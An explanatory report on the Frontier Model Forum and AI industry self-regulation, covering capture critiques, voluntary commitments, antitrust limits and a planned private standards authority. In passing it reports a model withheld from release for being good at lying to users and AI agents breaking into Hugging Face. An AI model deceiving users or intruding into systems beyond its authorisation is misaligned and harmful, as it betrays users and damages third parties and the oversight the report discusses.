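| Exclusion | Incumbents favor standards that their rivals can't afford to meet | A definition or safeguard that burdens small or open-model developers |
| Substitution | Voluntary standards make a law seem less urgent | A legislator citing the Forum's work as a reason to wait |

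### Conflict of interest

Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the AI testing organization Humane Intelligence, told Marketplace a week after the Forum's launch that relying on AI companies to understand the harms of their own models was like "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change". She argued that people who have to make a profit from a product will see its dangers differently from people who don't, though she didn't doubt the companies' expertise.

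Chowdhury wanted a body that included governments, civil society and the firms that build on other companies' models. She considered Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, a useful precedent. A trust pays the Board's members, so Meta doesn't control the money, and the Board's decisions are enforceable. The Forum has neither feature. She still called the Forum a step in the right direction, and hoped it would "very quickly" let governments and civil society join. More than three years later, all the Forum's members are still AI developers.

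What Chowdhury feared is usually called regulatory capture, a situation in which rules meant to serve the public come to serve the industry they cover. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society about how this might happen. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The channels of influence they mentioned most often were:

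- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying (13)
- funding and otherwise shaping academic research (10)
- managing what information officials receive (9)

Two of the interviewees' remarks fit the Forum rather well, although they weren't about it. One expert at a research organization considered "industry consensus" the biggest channel of influence by far, because governments often defer to it. The Forum used almost the same phrase when it reported an "emerging industry consensus" on its core biosafety threshold. The Forum's reports are also mostly technical, and a former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know much more than officials.

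But most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also set a demanding test for capture, which requires that industry influence caused a policy outcome that harms the public interest. A company that persuades an agency to adopt a good rule has not captured the agency under this test.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and contentious interpretations of existing law. However, the articles came from periods when companies had the most reason to lobby, and a case that fits a pattern may not have changed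 any policy.

Neither study can establish whether the Forum writes lenient standards. The best evidence that it does is its 2024 brief on framework components, which weakened the Seoul promise to stop work on models whose risks a company couldn't control. The core biosafety threshold also came from the members' existing policies, so they could agree to it without changing those policies.

Other documents count against the objection. The Forum warned about "risk creep", which results from a way of measuring danger that three of its own members used. It also wrote that decisions on acceptable risk need public discussion. An organization that existed only to protect its members would have little reason to publish either statement. The conflict of interest is real and has probably weakened some of the guidance, but it hasn't stopped the Forum from admitting problems.

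### The argument from expertise

Defenders of industry standards have a good answer to Chowdhury's oil comparison. A climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can study a model the company hasn't released. The developer knows what went into the training data, which safeguards failed during testing and how users are trying to get around the rest. An official without this knowledge could easily write a test that every new model passes, or one that no laboratory can run.

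Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise. They also assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. Their solution is to divide the work:

1. Governments require companies to follow broad principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure.
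2. Companies work out how to do this.
3. Regulators and third parties closely check whether the result is good enough.
4. Regulators build up their own expertise, and replace some of the principles with specific rules as they learn what works.

They think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This seems right, because an inspector who couldn't design a better test can still notice that a company tested its model on only three biology questions.

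The Forum would fit into the second step, where its reports could save each company from having to invent the same methods. It becomes a problem when officials also rely on companies for the third step. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, and points out that the dominant technology companies supplying the expertise have their own interests at stake. Expertise is a strong reason to let developers write a first draft, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether it is strict enough.

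Government regulators have conflicts of interest too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups whose livelihoods AI might threaten, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could all try to sway a central AI regulator. A bar association might, for instance, demand a ban on legal advice from chatbots and call it a safety rule. This danger doesn't reduce the companies' own conflict of interest, but it is a reason to have more than one body check the rules, as the Health Effects Institute did with its two sponsors and separate review committee.

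### Promises that don't bind

A company can stop following a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how much this matters. It checked whether all 16 companies that signed the commitments, starting in July 2023, had kept them.

The original text has eight commitments, many of them vague. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, a commitment on societal risks became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

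| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company, Apple | 13% |
| Each of the six Forum members | At least 60% |
| Average for protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

The six Forum members received the six highest scores, partly because of how the scoring works. Two of the 30 indicators, together worth about 7 percentage points, are about having a forum or mechanism for sharing information, and a company can presumably satisfy at least one of them by being a member. But the published figures imply that the members' average was at least 16 points above that of the other companies, so most of the gap must have another cause.

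The Forum's guidance isn't necessarily the cause. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign, so they had more time than most other signatories. They are also among the biggest developers, with more staff to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) hardly suits them.

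Meta, a Forum member, is a more awkward case because it was one of 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, even though the Forum had published a brief on security practices five months before the study's cutoff. The study measured only what companies disclosed, so Meta may have had good security that it didn't describe, and secrecy about security is sometimes sensible. Still, a member could get this score without any visible consequence.

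Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company making them and allow the public to verify them. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report after six months on what they have done. The Forum could ask the same of its members without any new law.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the member that started the practice of writing frameworks, is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a promise. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

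Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards don't work. Anthropic would have had to stop under its old pledge, but under the new policy it could continue if OpenAI was a month behind. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which Anthropic also signed and which makes no exception for competition.

The change probably didn't break any Forum rule, and Anthropic remained a member. Members need a review process that can delay or suspend deployment, but they don't have to promise to use it.

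A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one will soon have the best model, and the public will be no safer. But this argument supports the critics of voluntary standards more than the defenders. If keeping a promise that its rivals haven't made would put a company too far behind, the company will drop the promise when it matters. A law that applied to all the companies would remove that problem, at least within one country.

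Anthropic made another exception in September. It decided not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute's voluntary testing, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The Forum favors voluntary evaluations by government experts, but it had no power to require one.

Voluntary restraint sometimes works. In the same month, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was good at lying to users. Fladgate quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision was expensive, and the kind of internal review the Forum requires could have led to it. However, OpenAI set the bar itself, and another company with the same test results might have released the model.

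### Are industry standards faster?

Defenders can argue that flexibility is worth some loss of certainty. According to Wang and colleagues, voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, aim for something better than avoiding legal liability, and follow the same practices in countries with different laws. If a 2023 statute had required particular tests, companies would now have to run those tests even though they would learn very little from them.

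*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argued early on that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI progress and that governments have little money to spend on improving it. Self-driving cars, for instance, still had no effective regulatory regime. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. But he and Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators that governments would license and oversee, rather than letting companies regulate themselves.

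One of the founders' statements in the launch announcement, published by Google, also described the Forum as "well-positioned to act quickly". Its record on speed so far is mixed. It published one document in its first nine months, and none of its preliminary taxonomies has a final version, but it plans to update its new jailbreak framework after a public comment period.

In comparison, NIST published its misuse guidelines, collected comments and released a revised draft in six months. California passed SB 53 and brought it into force while the Forum's taxonomies stayed preliminary. So the Forum hasn't yet shown that it can revise its documents faster than governments, although the jailbreak framework may turn out to be a good example of it doing so. It could probably replace a bad definition within weeks, since it has only six members and no legislature to persuade.

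### Harms outside the Forum's scope

When the Forum launched, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected that fears of machines that "come alive and take over" distract people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. The Financial Times reported her remarks, which also appear in PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*.

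Her description doesn't fit the Forum's later work, most of which is about people who misuse models for biological weapons or hacking, not machines with plans of their own. But she was right that the Forum would leave out the harms on her list. For example, a company could follow all of the Forum's guidance on capability assessments and never find out that the model it sells for screening job applicants rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

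The members accepted a wider responsibility in their July 2023 commitments to the White House, which included research on "harmful bias and discrimination" and on privacy. The Forum also started with a wider range of risks than it covers now.

Some critics think the narrow focus does active harm. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the safety label could give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety" and make it seem normal. The research program AlgoSoc (2023) wrote after the Bletchley Park summit that the discussion of frontier models increasingly looked like "safety washing". For example, the developer of the applicant-screening model could advertise that the model had passed a frontier safety assessment, and a customer might reasonably assume that someone had checked it for discrimination.

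Defenders usually reply that specialization is sensible. A virologist who designs tests for weapons knowledge has no particular skill at detecting biased hiring, and many countries already have discrimination laws and agencies that enforce them. Far fewer have an agency that can tell whether a chatbot can explain how to grow a virus. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) takes this view, and says that rules for frontier models should be only one part of a broader set of policies and that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems.

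That reply is convincing as long as work on frontier risks doesn't draw attention from everything else. One researcher Wei and colleagues interviewed thought it already did, because an outsized focus on generating text and images meant that police and military uses were ignored. This claim is hard to test, and nothing in the Forum's record shows an agency dropping work on discrimination because of a Forum document. The EU Code also covers harmful manipulation, which at least shows that officials can widen the list.

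The objection therefore describes the Forum's scope accurately, but its claim about the Forum's effects is unproven. The Forum could reduce the risk of confusion with little effort by asking members not to call a model "safe" when they have tested it only for autonomous behavior and for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

### Rivals and open models

Strict standards can also help the companies that write them. Suppose the required tests cost $5 million for each model. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% for a start-up that brings in $50 million. If the large company already runs the tests, the requirement adds nothing to its costs but still slows down the start-up. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suspected that some companies support regulation for this reason.

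Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a particular reason to worry about standards set by industry. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than those who can only use it through a restricted service, and that very few people will have full access. It criticizes *Frontier AI Regulation* and notes that many of that paper's contributors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

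Some of the Forum's guidance would be hard for developers of open models to follow. Two of its five types of mitigation, access control and monitoring, depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. A company that has published its weights can't check who is using them or block an account. A law that required all five types would in effect ban the open release of any model it covered. The Forum doesn't propose such a law, and Meta, one of its members, has released open models.

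The definition of a frontier model also affects who takes part in setting standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, a definition two of its authors repeated in Lawfare. The Forum defines them as models that outperform older ones, so a small company's strong but harmless model would meet the Forum's definition but possibly not the paper's. This burdens nobody for now, because the Forum uses its definition for membership and no law has adopted it. But a company well behind the leaders may not qualify as a member, so the firms with the most reason to worry about the cost of a standard have no vote on it.

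Overall, the evidence that the Forum is trying to shut out competitors is weak. Its most visible request to NIST was to emphasize marginal risk, which the AI Alliance also wanted, on behalf of open developers. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts worried instead that companies would get rules that were too weak. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulations that would shield them from competitors.

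### What competition law allows

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses four ways cooperation on safety could raise antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. The table gives invented examples, with a rough guess at the risk of each.

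| What the companies agree to do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new jailbreak | Low, since it helps them fix a flaw and reveals little about their business plans |
| Publish a common test for biological capabilities | Low, if competitors outside the group can use it too |
| Tell each other when they plan to release new models | High, because release dates are competitively sensitive |
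| Stop training together when any model crosses a threshold | High, because it restricts output |

Fear of an investigation can discourage companies from working together even when it would be legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what the law permits. That same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants new laws or guidance to protect safety work. He calls initiatives like the Forum "laudable" but notes that the Forum has published very few details about how its members share information. This makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that the members discuss only safety.

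The issue became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down AI development and asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some conversations about safety. A few days later, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

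Ferguson was alarmed that regulation could keep new competitors out while an exemption would let the existing ones stop competing with each other. A month earlier, he had called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and was encouraged that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The two statements are consistent, because a regulator has more to lose by letting companies coordinate if the market is already healthy.

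Others thought that Amodei was asking for something unnecessary. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* includes several of their replies:

- OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for his company, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety.
- Antitrust experts said that existing legal doctrines already allow companies to coordinate on preventing a catastrophe.
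- Several experts mentioned an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity.
- Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest of his own. The request also seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

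None of these remarks were about the Forum. Its published work is mostly definitions, descriptions of practice and warnings about attacks, which are at the safer end of the table above. But competition law limits what the Forum could become. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because a competitor might overtake it. A joint promise by all six members to pause would solve that problem among them, but it is also the kind of agreement most likely to get them investigated.

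### Voluntary standards in place of a law

The Forum launched at a convenient time for its founders. CNN (2023) reported that developers were uniting around voluntary safeguards before US and EU lawmakers were expected to push for binding legislation that fall. Bender said that regulation "needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people.

Voluntary standards could delay a law without anyone planning it. Legislators have limited time and will give lower priority to a problem that the industry seems to be handling. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study accused companies of selectively publicizing responsible practices to suggest that the government had less need to intervene. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

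Events since 2023 don't clearly show whether the Forum has held off regulation. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws, and Australia plans one, so the Forum didn't prevent regulation everywhere. The US still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, but Congress has many reasons not to pass one, including disagreement between the parties and President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down. The Forum is probably a minor reason, if it is one at all. The founders also weren't all against regulation. Confino (2023) recalled in Fortune that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited "regulatory interventions" when he testified to Congress two months before the Forum's launch.

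The Forum's own advice slightly supports the objection. It favored voluntary reporting of near misses, and existing information-sharing channels over new ones, where a legislature might have considered mandatory arrangements. But these subjects are narrow, and the Forum hasn't argued that its guidance makes a frontier AI law unnecessary.

Defenders think voluntary standards make good laws more likely. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in the same month as the Forum's launch, is the best statement of this view. Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulation of frontier models needs three building blocks:

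- a process for setting safety standards and updating them
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as registration and reporting requirements
- ways to make sure that companies comply, possibly including licenses

Companies can start on the first of these before a law exists. If a legislature wants developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, somebody has to know how to run such a test, how long it takes and what can go wrong. People can learn this through a few years of voluntary practice, which also gives inspectors established procedures to examine. SB 53 partly followed this pattern by making the frameworks that companies had been writing voluntarily a legal requirement.

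Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation "an important first step" but consider it unlikely to provide enough protection. They want governments to help create the standards and to enforce them, and they want many groups besides developers to take part in the process. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The acknowledgments list Meserole, who became the Forum's director that October, and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto, who now sits on the Forum's board. Neither necessarily agreed with the conclusions, but the people who built the Forum could easily have known the argument that self-regulation would probably not be enough.

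The companies' commitments to the White House were likewise meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Forum's guidance has no such end point. The Forum's policy against lobbying for specific measures also makes it unlikely to tell Congress that a voluntary practice has stopped working and needs legal backing, even though its staff might be among the first to know.

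## Why are three members planning a separate standards authority?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body that does more than publish guidance, so they are planning one that would write testing standards and certify auditors. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted the federal government to supervise it, but went ahead on their own after a White House plan for such a body stalled. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet, The Information.

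### From a supervised body to a private one

In the five weeks to mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted outsiders to test models before release. They also wanted a single American-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it considered too dangerous.

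The members disagreed about how much power the government should have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

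In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

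Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea within a week. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted a Bloomberg report from 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

The White House then drafted an executive order but never issued it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account, says it stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both explanations could be true, but both articles rely on the same report in The Information, so neither confirms the other.

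李 also wrote that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. If so, officials encouraged the private plan even though they weren't going to supervise it.

The companies were already discussing the plan before Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay of 12 September. Their working group had met several times since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong report. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* also dated the talks to before the essay. The essay didn't start the plan, though it probably gave it more publicity.

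OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is the best evidence that the plan is real, because a company involved went on the record. The details about the body's name, its functions and the loss of government oversight come from The Information's report nine days later.

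### What the authority would do

According to accounts of that report, the authority would:

- support third-party tests of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into standards that someone can test
- certify independent auditors

The third task could be the hardest. If a company has promised to "test for biological risks before release", a testable standard would have to specify which tests the company runs, how much help with a weapon is too much, and what happens if the model provides that much. The Forum's members left these questions open when they agreed on the core biosafety threshold.

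The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should test models as well as write standards. Some members doubt that CAISI, the government's testing center, has the resources to test enough, and want to add to its tests. Hassabis had expected any such body to need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to hire good engineers and pay for computing power. A body that only wrote standards could be much cheaper.

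The companies also have to settle who the standards would cover. 李 reported that the first round of assessments would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models, although the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the criteria for which models need an assessment. Unlike the Forum's definition of a frontier model, these criteria would decide whose models face scrutiny, so competitors would have much more reason to fight over them.

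The people under discussion for the top jobs include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar about becoming chief executive, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same report. They had not contacted everyone under discussion.

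Choosing appointees from both parties would help the authority survive a change of government, but unlike the Health Effects Institute's rules, it wouldn't give a regulator a say in the appointments. One candidate for scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which evaluates models from these companies. She knows the subject well, but she would be advising on standards for her own organization's work.

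### Has it launched?

The authority had apparently not launched by early December 2026. The companies hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Articles saying that the companies "are creating" the body describe this plan, and only an announcement by the companies or the authority would establish that it exists.

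A November dispute over outside evaluators' access to OpenAI suggests that the authority wasn't issuing standards yet. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". Researchers complained that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

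OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it would help develop best practices. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Both sides may be partly right, since "employee-like" has no agreed meaning. For now OpenAI decides what the term means. An outside body with its own definition could tell the public whether the company had kept its promise.

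### How FINRA works

FINRA is a full self-regulatory organization: a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses individual professionals and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA can examine a member's books and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm loses its right to deal with the public. FINRA's board has more people from outside the industry than from inside it.

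FINRA can't simply impose whatever rules its members like. A new rule usually goes through three steps:

1. FINRA drafts the rule and files it with the SEC.
2. The SEC publishes the draft and invites comments.
3. The SEC approves or rejects it.

The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself, and brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC. In November 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC could review the decision. The court doubted that a private body could put a company out of business without the government checking first. An AI authority with no public supervisor would have trouble getting that power.

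The three AI companies could agree by contract to pay fines, as clubs in a sports league do. But if the authority found a member's new model dangerous and told the company to hold it back, the company could leave the authority and release the model the next day. The main consequence would be embarrassment, whereas a broker that defied FINRA could lose its business.

Public supervision doesn't guarantee success either. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA, and neither FINRA nor the SEC discovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

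It also requires a capable supervisor. The SEC's budget is roughly $2 billion a year, about 200 times CAISI's. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Even if the executive order had gone through, the government would have needed to build up CAISI or find another agency that could check the new body's work.

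### The nuclear industry's institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is a closer match for the private plan, because companies founded it themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the companies founded the institute later that year.

The law doesn't require membership in the institute, but every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants visits each site to watch the operators work, look for weaknesses and grade the plant. The institute keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how they compare with their peers, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

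The companies accepted this partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about each other. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the whole industry faced questions. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

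But the nuclear institute had the backing of a government regulator from the start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down. In the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but peer pressure alone did not bring the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant operator's top executives left the following year.

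In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an engineer could show a visitor from another company everything without losing customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete directly. An inspector from one of them who spent two weeks inside another would learn things worth a great deal of money, so the authority would probably need outside inspectors.

The table compares the four bodies, with the planned authority as press reports describe it.

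| | FINRA | Nuclear institute | Frontier Model Forum | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Member firms | Member companies | Member companies | Not announced, presumably the companies |
| Who must join? | Most firms that sell securities to the public | Nobody by law, but all US plant operators belong | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Who inspects? | FINRA's own examiners | Institute staff and people from other plants | Nobody | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps also the authority |
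| What sanctions exist? | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Bad grades, higher insurance costs, peer pressure | None for ignoring its guidance | Not announced |
| Which public body supervises? | The SEC | None directly, but the NRC regulates the plants | None | None |

The planned private authority would be more active than the Forum, but it would still answer mainly to the companies, as the Forum does, unless they give real control to independent board members. Hassabis's original version came much closer to Guston's idea of a boundary organization because it would have answered to the government as well as to the companies.

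### Does the Forum have a future?

The plan suggests that three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, think the Forum can't do certain jobs. They appoint half of its board, so they could have proposed that it certify auditors or write testable standards. The Forum has already published on incident reporting and third-party assessments, two of the authority's main subjects. Building a new organization takes time and money, so the three companies presumably had a reason not to use the one they already pay for.

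The three members haven't explained their decision publicly, but there are some plausible reasons. The Forum's budget wouldn't pay for much large-scale testing, and its staff might find it awkward to judge its members. Meta is also a member, and its chief executive reportedly helped stop the draft order. The three companies may find it easier to start without Meta because they want enforceable standards and it doesn't.

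Alternatively, the two bodies could divide the work. Brokers have a trade association, SIFMA, which represents the industry, and a separate body, FINRA, which polices it. Similarly, the Forum could keep running its confidential channel and research fund, while the authority could write standards and certify the people who check compliance. A company might report a new jailbreak more freely to a body that cannot punish it.

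The evidence slightly favors a division of labor between the Forum and the new authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all endorsed the jailbreak rating framework that the Forum published in November, two months after the reports about the authority. They would have had less reason to endorse it if they planned to abandon the Forum soon. But no published plan assigns tasks to the two bodies, and a division would still confirm that the companies don't expect the Forum to enforce anything.

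According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum was skeptical for a different reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating another organization, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's founders never set up the advisory board they promised in 2023, which gives this view some support. The authority would deserve more credit once it had failed a model or refused to certify an auditor.

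### Gates, Clegg and the companies' answer

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, also criticized the industry's self-regulation, at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Stan reported both remarks in an article about the authority, but Gates and Clegg seem to have been talking about self-regulation in general.

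The companies mostly agree that self-regulation isn't enough. According to etnet, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that the leading laboratories had to create a standards body even without government support. He presented the private body as an interim measure. He also said the world should trust American AI companies to act responsibly, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Gates's view.

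By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan. In the same week, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

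These statements make it harder to accuse the companies of using the authority to avoid a law, but the companies could still gain from such a law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

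David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small developers can't. The same objection would apply to the authority if its tests became compulsory. If the first round leaves out most open developers, they won't face those costs at first, but nobody will check their models either.

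According to The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked who gets to help write the rules. Hassabis proposed a board with seats for open-source developers, which would partly address that concern, but the reports about the private version don't mention such seats.

### The White House accord

Five days after The Information described the authority, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Amodei and others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

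According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, the accord asks each company to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment
- give an internal team the power to verify its safety controls
- submit to an independent external auditor
- appoint a board committee to oversee all this

The signatories only partly overlap with the Forum's members:

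| Company | Forum member | Planning the authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | Not reported | Yes |

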